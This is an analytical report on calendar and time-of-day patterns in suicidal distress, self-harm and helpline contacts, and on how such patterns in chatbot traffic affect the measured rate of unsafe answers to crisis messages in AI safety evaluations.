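Deaths by suicide peak on Mondays in most countries. In the website study, suicidal thoughts were also worst early in the week, on Monday or Tuesday depending on the question. The differences between days were small compared with those between hours or months.

The weekly pattern of Irish hospital visits varied by age. Teenagers made 17.6% of their visits on Mondays and 11.7% on Saturdays, whereas an even spread would put 14.3% on each day. Young adults came most often on Sundays (17.2%), and adults over 25 had a similar but more even pattern. A test that samples only weekday conversations would therefore miss the busiest day for young adults, though it would include the busiest day for teenagers.

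Some services are quieter at weekends. *Weekly and monthly patterns in suicide-related emergency care visits* (Hernández-Calle and Bravo-Ortiz, 2021) reports that a Madrid hospital had 1.8 visits a day for suicidal thoughts or attempts at weekends in 2019, and 2.5 on weekdays. The emergency department was open all week, but the doctors' surgeries and schools that might send someone there were mostly closed at weekends, so the difference may reflect referrals more than distress.

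That explanation works less well for the Dutch helpline, which people contact directly. Each weekend day had about 12.7% of the week's phone calls, and each weekday about 15%. De Boer and colleagues counted people when they made contact, including those who gave up waiting, so a shortage of counsellors cannot explain the weekend drop. Chats fell on Friday and again on Saturday, then rose on Sunday. The chat pattern is probably the better guide to chatbot use, because typing to a counsellor is more like using a chatbot than phoning is.

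These cycles are regular enough to plan around. The researchers' best model predicted the next day's number of chats with an average error of about 8%. Reusing the number from the same day the week before gave an error of about 12%.

Daily totals can also hide changes in timing. *Patterns and characteristics of 'calls of despair'*, a study of ambulance calls in Yorkshire, England, found that the number of calls about suicidal thoughts did not differ noticeably between days of the week. But in its hourly figures, these calls were about 35% more frequent on Saturdays and Sundays than on weekdays between midnight and 6 am, and about 23% less frequent between 9 am and 6 pm. The same people may be awake later, but a chatbot would still receive more of their messages at night, when fewer other services are open.

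### The month of the year

Freichel and O'Shea found that the desire to die was highest in December and lowest in June. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern for suicides, which in most northern countries peak in spring or summer and are lowest around December. The researchers had expected suicidal thoughts to follow the same cycle as suicides. The difference between December and June was about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in the whole sample, and 0.36 of one among the 3,247 people who had previously attempted suicide. When they tested each group separately, the yearly cycle was statistically significant only for people with a previous attempt.

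A small change in the average can mean a large change in the share of people with extreme scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would raise the share of people scoring more than two standard deviations above the June average from 2.3% to 4.0%. The true change could be quite different, because real scores of this kind are lopsided and comparing the highest month with the lowest exaggerates the swing.

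Freichel and O'Shea propose a threshold model to explain why suicidal thoughts peak months before suicides do. In their model, people at risk have the strongest desire to die in midwinter but little energy to act on it. In spring, their energy and mood start to recover while some of the desire to die remains, and this combination is the most dangerous. By summer, many have improved enough to be safer. They note that risk is also high just after people start taking antidepressants and just after they leave psychiatric hospital, when many are beginning to improve.

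The model is speculative. The researchers proposed it after finding a December peak that they had not predicted, and they did not follow anyone from winter into spring. They put the lag at three to four months, but deaths in most northern countries peak in April or May, four or five months after December. Recent American deaths peak in July and August, which makes the lag seven or eight months. The researchers also cite a reaction-time test of how closely people associate themselves with death or self-harm as evidence that winter has a delayed effect. Scores peaked in February, but this evidence weakened when they left out one of the four versions of the test.

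Even if the model is wrong, the December peak in suicidal thoughts matters to an evaluator. Conversations from that month may include an unusually large share of people with such thoughts, even though the number of suicide deaths is low.

Hospital data do not clearly show which month has the most distress. In Ireland, visits by adults were spread almost evenly over the year, with a slight peak in July, which had 9.2% of visits rather than the expected 8.5% or so. The Madrid hospital had the most visits in February and September and the fewest in April and May. But it had only about 70 such visits a month, so months could differ by ten or more visits by chance.

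Helplines have grown so fast that any yearly cycle is hard to see. Calls and chats to the Dutch line rose from 58,114 in 2017 to 148,868 in 2021, and de Boer and colleagues found no significant yearly cycle, possibly because they had too few years of data. KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary* (2025) reports that monthly contacts with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States were 303,332 in May 2022, just before the 988 number launched, and have been about 600,000 since early 2025.

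Staffing can also distort the monthly figures. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* reports that Nevada centres answered between 73% and 89% of the calls routed to them during 2025. Answered calls could therefore have risen by about 22% with no change in the number of people calling.

### Christmas and other public holidays

Hospital visits for self-harm fall before Christmas, at least in Britain. *Variation in deliberate self-harm around Christmas and New Year* (2007) covers 31,369 visits to an Oxford hospital between 1976 and 2003. After adjusting for weekday, month and year, the researchers found 30% to 40% fewer visits than expected on each day from 19 to 26 December except the 23rd. Among people under 25, visits fell by about 60% on several days over Christmas and New Year.

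The Oxford study found no significant rise on any of the next 11 days, which suggests that many of the missing visits were not just postponed. But the hospital had only about three visits a day, or 86 for each calendar date over the 28 years, so the study could easily have missed a 20% rise on a single date.

A 1991 study by Masterton, summarised in the evidence review collection BestBETs, covered 22,169 hospital admissions for self-harm in Edinburgh. Women's admissions were about 20% below the yearly average for the four weeks before New Year's Day and 11% above it in the following week. The rise offset only about a seventh of the earlier shortfall. Men's admissions did not change significantly.

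Irish hospitals seem to get more self-harm visits on public holidays, but the sources differ on how many more. According to the National Suicide Research Foundation's *The Impact of Alcohol on Self-Harm on Public Holidays* (2016), they averaged 36 visits on bank holidays between 2007 and 2013, compared with 32 across all days. New Year's Day averaged 56 and St Patrick's Day 42. *The paradox of public holidays* (2017), which extended the period to 2015, describes holiday visits as elevated at 32 a day, but its total of 104,371 visits over nine years also averages about 32 a day. It also ranks St Patrick's Day highest, with 44, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure for New Year's Day. The evidence for an increase is stronger for those two days than for holidays in general.

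Alcohol has a clearer link with holidays. The National Suicide Research Foundation found that alcohol played a part in 46% of self-harm visits on bank holidays and 39% on other days. The share reached 52% on Christmas Eve and Christmas Day, The Journal reported. In Oxford, visits by people who had been drinking but did not habitually misuse alcohol were 3.5 times as frequent as expected on New Year's Day. In Yorkshire, ambulance calls about drugs or alcohol were about 72% more frequent between midnight and 6 am at weekends than on weekdays. Ambulances and emergency departments work all night, so opening hours cannot explain the increase, which probably reflects when people drink. The true numbers may be higher because hospital staff don't always record alcohol.

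Helplines also tend to be quieter on Christmas Day. In *Mental health, family, isolation and loneliness expected to be top concerns*, Samaritans predicted about 10,000 calls, compared with a year-round daily average of about 15,600. In Ireland, Samaritans (2024) predicted 800 calls, 17% below the daily average for December. The Journal (2014) reported that in 2013 the Irish line took 520 calls on Christmas Day and 758 on 30 December, its busiest day of the holiday period. These figures count calls that volunteers answer, so they could fall because fewer volunteers are on shift, even if just as many people call.

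For young people, privacy may be part of the explanation. The Trevor Project's *Holiday Crisis Trends* analysed contacts with its American crisis service for LGBTQ youth during the 2018 holidays. Compared with the same weekdays in the previous four weeks, contacts fell by about 30% over Thanksgiving, 40% over Christmas Eve and Christmas Day, and 20% over New Year's Eve and New Year's Day. They then rose to about 20% above normal for two days after each holiday.

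At Christmas, the rise makes up for about half of the missing contacts. At New Year it makes up for all of them, although the comparison period for New Year includes the quiet days of Christmas. The Trevor Project suggests that young people may be unable to reach out while relatives are close by, or may enjoy the company and feel lonely afterwards. If the first explanation is right, their distress did not decrease over the holiday, and a silent conversation with a chatbot might be easier than a phone call in a full house. If the second is right, chatbot conversations about distress should show the same dip and rebound. One year of data from one service is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

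There is little evidence that loneliness peaks at Christmas. Samaritans lists loneliness and isolation among the main reasons for calls in Ireland, but this does not show that they are more common in December. *No link between social admissions of elderly people and Christmas time* (Colaco and Schmidt, 2013) compared admissions of people aged 70 or over to a Danish hospital on 23–25 December 2011 with those on three days in November, and found no Christmas increase in admissions for social reasons. A comparison of so few days at one hospital could detect only a large effect, and many lonely people would never go to hospital.

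People in distress can also make up a larger share of a service's contacts on a holiday when total contacts fall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center cites a newspaper report that this happened in Brevard County, Florida, over Thanksgiving weekend in 2024, when mental health calls to an emergency line rose as a share of all calls while the total number of calls fell.

### Teenagers and the school year

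School-age teenagers need to be considered separately, because fewer of them die by suicide in summer, when adult suicides are relatively high. *Back to school blues* (Hansen and Lang, 2011) compared monthly suicide rates across American states between 1980 and 2004. For 14- to 18-year-olds, the annualised rate fell from 7.94 per 100,000 in May to 6.39 in June. It stayed low in July and August, rose in September and fell again in December. The summer drop disappeared at about 18, the age at which most Americans leave school, and the rate for 19- to 25-year-olds was slightly higher in summer.

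Hansen and Lang tested several explanations other than school. The pattern remained after they adjusted for rainfall, unemployment and divorce rates. Teenage deaths from murder and car accidents rose in summer, so the fall in suicides was not part of a general fall in deaths. They also considered seasonal affective disorder, a form of depression that usually returns each winter. Its symptoms should ease gradually during spring, but teenage suicides dropped suddenly in June. The disorder is also more common in northern states, yet the summer fall was no larger there than in the south.

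The sudden drop in June and the lack of a north–south difference are better evidence against seasonal affective disorder than the sex difference that Hansen and Lang also cite. They argue that the disorder, which doctors diagnose more often in women, cannot explain a fall that boys are driving. But as a proportion of each average, the fall was larger for girls (about 22%, against about 16% for boys). Boys had the larger fall in deaths per 100,000 (1.90, against 0.65 for girls), but their suicide rate is about four times as high.

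Differences in term dates allow a more direct test. *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* (Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, 2024) used mobile-phone activity at schools in 2019 to estimate when term began and ended in each American county, then compared suicides among 12- to 18-year-olds from 1990 to 2019. Suicides rose in August where schools reopened early that month, but stayed low until September where schools reopened in September. The June fall was also smaller where term continued into late June.

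A seasonal cause could explain this pattern only if it shifted with local term dates. The comparison is imperfect because many of the early-starting counties are in the south and the method assumes that term dates had changed little since 1990. An earlier version of the study, Hansen, Sabia and Schaller (2022), reports that the suicide rate was 16% to 22% lower in June, July and August than in January, and about 19% lower in December.

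When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, youth suicides fell by about 25%, three months before their usual summer decline. So much else changed that month that this decline alone is weak evidence that schools affect suicides. The reopenings are better evidence because they happened at different times in different counties. Hansen and colleagues estimate that moving from mostly closed to fully open schools raised youth suicides by 12% to 18%. They adjusted for COVID-19 deaths and for visits to restaurants and bars, a proxy for how far normal life had resumed. Suicides among 19- to 25-year-olds did not change with school reopening.

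The researchers think bullying is probably part of the explanation, because Google searches about it fell when schools closed and rose when they reopened. Searches are an indirect measure of bullying, and some probably come from worried parents. School is also one of many influences on young people's mental health, and it gives some pupils support they lack at home. Reopening had about the same effect on weekday and weekend suicides, so weekends during term are not necessarily safer for teenagers than weekdays.

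Irish hospital visits support the link with the school year. Visits by 13- to 17-year-olds were most common in January (9.5% of the year's total) and least common in June, July and August (6.7% to 6.9% each), with another low in December (7.3%). Visits by children aged 8 to 12 also fell in July and August, although the study includes only 656 of them in 13 years. The summer fall probably reflects less severe distress as well as less reporting. A hospital visit often depends on an adult noticing a problem, and teachers do not see children in the holidays, but deaths follow a similar calendar and do not depend on anyone seeking help.

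A chatbot may still receive as many messages from distressed teenagers in July as in term time. Hansen and colleagues warn that changes in suicide may not match changes in the average young person's mental health. A lonely summer could make many teenagers unhappy without increasing deaths. Teenagers may also be online more. If the share of teenagers at risk fell by 20% in the holidays while teenagers' share of the chatbot's users rose by 25%, at-risk teenagers would make up the same share of all users as in term time.

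### Expected patterns in chatbot traffic

The last column of the table is inference, because none of these sources measured chatbot use. It assumes that people who confide in a chatbot resemble those who answer surveys, go to hospital or contact a crisis service. The evidence ratings apply only to the observed pattern.

| Group | Peak time | Size of effect | Strength of evidence | Expected in chatbot traffic (inference) |
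|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with suicidal thoughts | 4–5 am; December | December–June difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation | Moderate to weak: large sample, but volunteers who each answered once | Fewer messages at night, but a larger share from people at risk; possibly a larger share in December |
| Adults over 25 who self-harm | 8 pm to midnight | 23% of hospital visits in a sixth of the day | Strong for Ireland | The largest number of messages about self-harm in the evening |
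| Young adults (18–25) who self-harm | Midnight to 4 am; Sundays | 23% of visits in a sixth of the day; 17% on Sundays | Strong for Ireland | More messages in the early hours and on Sundays |
| School-age teenagers | Term time; late evening | Suicides 16–22% lower in summer than in January | Strong for deaths in the United States; Irish hospital visits agree | A larger share of teenagers at risk in term time, though more teenagers may be online in the holidays |
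| LGBTQ youth | The two days after a holiday | Contacts 20–40% lower on the holiday, then 20% higher | Weak: one service, one year | A rebound after the holiday; the dip may be smaller if chatbots feel more private |
| People who have been drinking | Weekend nights; New Year's Day | 72% more drug and alcohol calls in the early hours at weekends | Moderate: several sources agree, but each is local | More messages from intoxicated users on Friday and Saturday nights and at New Year |
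| Lonely or older people | No established peak | No Christmas increase in one small study | Weak | No basis for predicting a rise or fall |

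## What people ask chatbots at different times of the week and year

Published usage data support some of these expectations. Personal conversations make up a larger share of traffic at weekends, a larger share of health questions are emotional at night, and American homework messages fall by more than half in summer. The data contain very little information about people in crisis.

Most of the figures come from the companies that hold the conversations: Anthropic (which makes the chatbot Claude), Microsoft (Copilot) and OpenAI. They use broadly similar methods. They sample conversations, remove identifying details, and have a language model label each conversation by topic or purpose. They publish only totals, so outsiders cannot check the labels or sort the conversations differently.

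### Weekends and special dates

Earlier reports in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, each drew on a single week of conversations. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day, which allows weekdays to be compared with weekends. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, across the ordinary chat service and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. At weekends, a smaller share of conversations involved business letters, marketing copy and slide decks, and a larger share involved emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. The change was largest in high-income countries.

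The personal share would rise just as much at weekends if personal conversations held steady and all others fell by about 45%, so the rise does not mean that people confide in Claude more then. The "personal" label also covers more than 80% of the conversations that produced recipes, creative writing or guidance, so part of the rise may come from requests for recipes and fiction. The report gives figures for how much recipe and tax requests rise at their peaks, but none for emotional support, which matters more to a safety evaluator.

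Microsoft's data show a similar weekly rhythm. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from 7 January to 25 September 2025, or about 144,000 a day, excluding users signed in with a company or school account. In August, programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends, so consistently that the researchers could identify weekdays from this comparison alone.

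The Copilot figures rank topics from 1 (most common) to 30 (least common). Ranks give the direction of a change but not its size. A topic could double from 2% to 4% of conversations and keep its rank if the next topic up has 4.1%. It could also climb three places by gaining a tenth of a percentage point if several topics are close together. Evaluators therefore can't recover from ranks the shares w they need to calculate the overall failure rate. The figures also don't show changes in the total number of conversations, because the daily sample size is roughly constant.

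The topics people bring to chatbots also change around particular dates. Conversations about personal growth and wellness, a category that includes mental health, rose in rank before Valentine's Day 2025, and conversations about relationships spiked on the day itself. Tax questions to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on 15 April, the American filing deadline, and dropped sharply the next day. Most Americans have filed by May, so the increase over an average day of the year is probably smaller. Because the increase ended so quickly, a test that sampled conversations from the following week would have missed nearly all of it.

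### Times of day

People ask Claude for news at about 7 am and for recipes at about 6 pm, when recipe requests are 2.3 times as common as average. Requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 am, close to the time when visitors to a self-harm research website reported the strongest desire to die. The match is weak evidence of distress, because anyone who wants sleep advice at 5 am is probably having trouble sleeping, which has many causes. Anthropic also charts each topic's share of conversations, so a topic can peak before dawn even if few people are writing.

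On Copilot, religion and philosophy rise in the topic rankings during the night and stay high until dawn. Health and fitness ranks first on phones at every hour and in every month, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues interpret as a sign that people treat their phone as a constant confidant. But health's share of conversations could double at night without changing the ranking, because health is already first.

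*How people use Copilot for Health*, a later Microsoft study, covers more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026. According to DistilINFO, a news site that summarised the results, emotional well-being made up 3.3% of health questions in the morning and 5.2% at night, while questions about symptoms rose from 10.6% to 13.4%. These are relative increases of 58% and 26%.

These percentages are shares of health questions, so they do not show how much of Copilot's whole traffic is emotional at night. Worsening mood may also not explain the whole increase. One in seven of the personal health questions concerned somebody else, such as a child or parent, and carers may have more time to ask in the evening. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* also reports that conversations about emotional well-being are 75% more common on phones than on desktop computers, so the share could rise at night partly because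 fewer people are using computers.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States happen outside normal clinic hours (defined as 8 am to 5 pm local time). OpenAI presents this widely repeated figure as a sign that people need health information when clinics are closed.

OpenAI found that 70% of health questions were asked outside clinic hours, but it does not specify whether clinic hours include weekends. If clinics open from 8 am to 5 pm on Monday to Friday, 73% of the week is outside clinic hours, so 70% is slightly less than if people asked health questions evenly around the clock. If clinics keep those hours all seven days, 62.5% of the week is outside them, and 70% is modestly more than an even spread would produce.

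Waking hours are a fairer basis for comparison. Someone awake from 7 am to 11 pm spends 60% of that time outside the hours of a Monday-to-Friday clinic, which makes 70% a clearer excess. The best comparison would be with ChatGPT's other conversations. If seven in ten of those also happen outside clinic hours, health questions follow the general traffic. OpenAI does not publish that figure, so its statistic cannot show whether health questions make up more of the traffic at night.

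Evidence about who uses chatbots at night comes from outside the companies that make them. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 ChatGPT conversations donated by 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The participants also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms in the previous two weeks. The 195 people who scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms, had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for the other participants. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of all their conversations, compared with 3.1% for the others.

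People with at least moderate symptoms produced about a quarter of all the conversations. If the group averages apply to the conversation totals, they produced roughly 33% of conversations between 11 pm and 5 am and 24% at other times. This shift alone would raise mental health's share of conversations only from 3.7% to 3.9%, assuming each group discussed the topic as often by night as by day. A larger rise would require people to discuss mental health more often at night, and the study does not report those conversations by hour.

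The sample is also of limited use for describing the public. Participants chose to share their histories, and people in a severe crisis may be less likely to do so. The symptom score covers two weeks in spring 2026, but the conversations go back much further. Sehgal and colleagues add that insomnia, shift work and caring for others could explain the late hours.

### School terms

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared a sample of 1 million conversations from 5–12 February with a sample from the previous November (13–20 November, according to Anthropic's data files). Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's consumer service, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The report attributes part of the change to students on winter break and part to new, more casual users. Researchers can separate the effect of school holidays from changes that affect everyone by comparing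 countries with different term dates.

According to a footnote in Anthropic's report, coursework fell by 5 percentage points in countries where school was in session and by 12 points in countries where most students were on break. If coursework would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups, the break accounts for about 7 of the 12 points.

The school break accounts for much less of the worldwide fall in coursework. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries on break, 5 points elsewhere and 7 points on average, which implies that about 29% of the traffic came from countries on break. The break would then explain about 2 of the 7 points, and whatever lowered coursework everywhere would explain the other 5. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but they suggest that most of the drop was not due to school holidays.

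Anthropic does not list the countries or give each group's November share of coursework, which weakens the comparison. The same proportional fall is larger in percentage points when the starting share is higher. A 40% reduction takes 12 points off a share of 30% but only 5 points off a share of 12.5%. If countries on break started with much more coursework, the holiday's effect would be smaller than it looks. Data from two separate weeks also cannot show whether coursework returned when the break ended, which would be the best sign of a calendar shift.

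The rise in personal use also suggests an influx of new users. If work, personal use and coursework cover all conversations, work made up about 46% of both samples. If coursework had fallen to 12% and nothing else had changed, personal use would have risen to 38% and work to 50%. Instead, personal use gained all 7 points that coursework lost. The February sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. The newest users used 44% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. When an advertising campaign runs in the same week as a school break, its effect could easily be mistaken for a seasonal one.

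OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. The summer figure is 61% lower, but the typical difference between term and holiday is probably smaller, because the school-year figure is a peak and not an average.

The summer figure shows that learning continues all year, as OpenAI says, but the same two numbers also imply a large change in the mix of requests. The size of that change depends on total traffic, which the report doesn't give. Coursework made up 19% of Claude conversations in November. If homework made up the same share of American ChatGPT messages at its peak, and the number of homework messages then fell by 61% while everything else stayed the same, every other topic's share would rise by about 13%. If emotional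 support started at 10% of messages, it would rise to 11.3% with no additional messages about it.

Homework messages also climb on Sunday evenings. During term, users at that time include students finishing assignments as well as people using chatbots in their time off work. A test that sorts conversations only into weekdays and weekends would group Saturday morning with Sunday night. People aged 18 to 21 sent 30% of the messages in the homework analysis, so much of this traffic follows university calendars, which differ from school calendars.

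Copilot's rankings shifted in the same direction in the summer of 2025, when science and "language learning and translation" became less common and entertainment rose. The decline may have been larger among students, because Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded anyone who had signed in with a school account.

School holidays therefore matter for safety testing in at least two ways. It is fairly certain that other topics make up a larger share of conversations when students have less homework. Teenagers may also use chatbots for different purposes during the holidays, when fewer of them die by suicide, but none of these sources reports what they discuss instead.

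### The claim that ChatGPT empties in summer

In August 2025, Futurism reported that ChatGPT use had collapsed when American schools closed. It cited data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies through a single connection. Average daily use of OpenAI's models on OpenRouter fell 54%, from 79.6 billion tokens (pieces of text about four characters long) in May to 36.7 billion in June. Sherwood News repeated the figures and added that use was picking up again as the new school year approached.

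OpenRouter's customers are largely developers who connect their own software to a model, so its data do not include pupils who use the ChatGPT app. Futurism acknowledges that the data do not reflect every ChatGPT user, but this understates the problem because OpenRouter does not measure ChatGPT use at all.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a chatbot. A company that processed 100,000 documents a day at 100,000 tokens each would use 10 billion tokens, an eighth of the May average. A few such customers could account for most of the drop by finishing a project or switching to another company's model. Use also fell at weekends, which Futurism treats as further evidence that the users were students, but offices close at weekends too. The recovery in August coincided with the release of GPT-5, a new OpenAI model that developers would have wanted to try.

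A summer collapse in ChatGPT's traffic is implausible. According to Slashdot's summary of an OpenAI study, users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day in 2025, or about 18 billion a week. In the 2026 figures, Americans send about 280 million fewer homework messages a week in summer than at the peak, which is 1.5% of that total. Students in other countries have holidays too, but the drop would have to be more than thirty times as large to halve the traffic.

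The claim is partly right, because students do use chatbots less in the holidays. Futurism also cites a Rutgers University study of 10,000 ChatGPT prompts, in which student use followed the academic calendar and nearly stopped during spring break and summer. But this finding is about students' own use, so it cannot show what share of ChatGPT's total traffic comes from them.

### New users or changed habits

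Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated the effects of new users and changed habits on slow shifts in what people ask. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, excluding anyone who had used it in the previous three months so that most of the sample would be new users. For comparison, they sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from all users who met the same condition.

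Over those six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Across the study's measures, shifts in the population were about three times as large as shifts within individual users. People who joined later behaved differently from the start, and their arrival accounted for most of the trend.

Hicke and Tomlinson's method cannot show whether calendar shifts also come mainly from new arrivals. They numbered each person's days of use in order, split them into quarters, and compared the first quarter with the last. Someone who asks about spreadsheets every weekday and about a divorce every Sunday would look stable, because each quarter contains both topics.

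New accounts probably explain little of the weekly pattern, since a service does not gain a new set of users each Saturday and lose them each Monday. Instead, the same people may turn from work to personal matters at weekends, or people who rarely use a chatbot for work may make up a larger share of weekend users. The published weekend figures are consistent with both explanations, but a company could distinguish between them using account data it already has.

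Over longer periods, seasonal changes are harder to separate from the effects of growth. Programming was much more common on Copilot in January 2025 than in September. Costa-Gomes and colleagues attribute this to existing users broadening their habits and less technical users joining. But the data include only one January and one September, so it is also possible that programming is more popular in winter.

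The same problem affects OpenAI's finding that long-term users' daily activity had levelled off since June 2025, while new users supplied almost all recent growth. The study's messages end in July, so the start of the summer holidays could partly explain the levelling-off.

### December and crisis conversations

Almost none of the published figures on chatbot use cover Christmas and New Year, when schools and offices close and suicide deaths change most sharply.

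| Source | Dates of the conversations | Form of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 report | At least mid-April to May 2026 | Shares by day and hour |
| Anthropic, March 2026 report | One week in November 2025 and one in February 2026 | Shares by week |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 7 January to 25 September 2025 | Ranks by hour, day and month |
| *How people use Copilot for Health* | January 2026 | Shares of health questions by time of day |
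| OpenAI, homework | 5 January to 19 July 2026 (hourly chart) | Shares by hour; weekly message counts |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | April to September 2024 | Shares and averages over six months |

One published series does include a December. OpenAI Signals, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a regularly updated record of ChatGPT use, charts each adult age group's share of messages from July 2024 to November 2025. However, each point is a 28-day average, which removes the weekly cycle and shrinks the effect of short holidays. If young adults' share of messages fell by 8 percentage points for one week, the line would dip by only 2 points. Signals also excludes users who have said they are under 18, the group whose days depend most on the school calendar.

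None of these sources breaks down conversations with people in crisis by day or month. The closest evidence is the weekend rise in emotional support that Anthropic reported without figures, the night-time rise in emotional questions on Copilot, and the late hours at which people with depressive symptoms use chatbots. Among people who had used ChatGPT in at least six different months, Sehgal and colleagues also found that those with more symptoms had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations. This shows that the subject recurs, but the study does not report whether it recurs at the same time of year for different people.

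Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold small counts than national or worldwide totals, and OpenAI and Microsoft publish only figures that cover many people. OpenAI counted more than 800 million regular users at the start of 2026. If one in a thousand showed signs of crisis in a given week, that would be more than 800,000 people, far above the minimum of 200 users behind every figure in Hicke and Tomlinson's study. A developer could publish such totals every week without exposing anyone, and three or four years of them would show whether the December peak in suicidal thoughts also appears in chatbot conversations.

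## How much a change in users alters the number of unsafe answers

No developer has published crisis conversations by date, so an evaluator can only estimate how much a calendar-driven change in users alters the number of unsafe answers. In the examples below, the prevalence of suicidal signs and ChatGPT's traffic totals come from published sources. The failure rates, the detector's accuracy and the changes in user mix are illustrative unless a source is cited.

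### Published estimates of prevalence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025). Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, 0.05% is about 1.25 million messages a day.

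The message figure is better for comparing dates. The user figure counts anyone who has even one explicit conversation during the week, so it depends on the length of the period and how often people log in. A two-day holiday and a normal week would give different percentages even if nobody's state of mind had changed.

Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figure. *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports that OpenAI had 1.2 billion users by October 2026. If they all use ChatGPT weekly and the 0.15% still holds, that is 1.8 million people a week. Anthropic rated about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of vulnerability, including acute crises, but they all came from one week in December 2025, so they cannot show whether December is unusual.

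OpenAI probably has no long record to compare with either. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators at one time did not search conversations for signs of self-harm. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions, methods and users change. If the figure for a future December were 0.06%, the season would be one of several possible explanations.

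### A larger share without more crisis messages

Personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Suppose a chatbot with the same pattern receives a million messages on a weekday, of which 350,000 are personal. Suppose also that on any day one personal message in 700 is a crisis message, and that all crisis messages are personal. The chatbot then receives 500 crisis messages that weekday. Its personal share could rise to 50% at the weekend in at least three different ways.

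| Case | All messages | Personal messages | Crisis messages | Crisis share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 1,000,000 | 350,000 | 500 | 0.050% |
| Weekend: only other messages fall | 700,000 | 350,000 | 500 | 0.071% |
| Weekend: people switch to personal topics | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 714 | 0.071% |
| Weekend: only personal messages rise | 1,300,000 | 650,000 | 929 | 0.071% |

The share of crisis messages rises by a factor of 1.43 in all three cases, but the increase in their number ranges from zero to 86%. Daily message totals would show which case applies. The one-in-700 assumption may also be wrong, because weekend conversations include more recipes and games, which would lower the share of crisis messages.

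A safety team needs the share when it measures something per message, such as the makeup of a test set or the accuracy of a detector. It needs the count to estimate total harm or to plan staffing. The chance that one person in crisis gets a bad answer depends only on the conditional failure rate.

A change of this kind barely affects the overall failure rate. If the model answers 2% of crisis messages and 0.1% of all other messages badly, the weekend shift raises the overall rate from 101.0 to 101.4 bad answers per 100,000 messages. Bad answers to crisis messages rise from 1.0 to 1.4 per 100,000 messages of all kinds, but that increase is small next to the roughly 100 other failures, so a team has to track crisis messages separately to see it.

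The weekend shift in the self-harm failure rate can be as large as the difference between two models. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns (replies by the model) for GPT-5.4 and 5.0 for the earlier GPT-5.2. If failures rise in proportion to the crisis share, a weekday rate of 3.7 would become 5.3 at the weekend, cancelling the improvement over GPT-5.2. Both measured rates come from few failures, so part of the difference between the models may be chance.

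### More minors among people in crisis

A change in the user mix can raise the failure rate within crisis conversations as well. Suppose the model answers badly in 6% of crisis conversations with minors and 2% of those with adults. If minors account for 10% of these conversations, the combined rate is

0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.4%

If their share doubles, it is

0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 2% = 2.8%

A developer with a limit of 2.5% would approve the model on the first mix of users and reject it on the second, although the model has not changed. The increase in the overall failure rate equals the change in the minors' share multiplied by the gap between the two groups' failure rates. Here, the share rises by 10 percentage points and the gap is 4 points, so the overall rate rises by 0.4 points. With a gap of 1 point, the same change in share would add 0.1 points.

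When minors make up a larger share of crisis conversations, the number of bad answers can rise or fall. Suppose there are 1,000 crisis conversations a day, 100 of them with minors, and 24 bad answers. If conversations with minors rise to 225 and those with adults stay at 900, minors reach a 20% share, the failure rate is 2.8%, and bad answers rise to about 32. If conversations with minors instead stay at 100 and those with adults fall to 400, the share and failure rate are the same, but bad answers fall to 14.

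School holidays could also reduce the minors' share, since teenage suicides fall in summer. Cutting that share from 10% to 5% would lower the combined rate to 2.2%.

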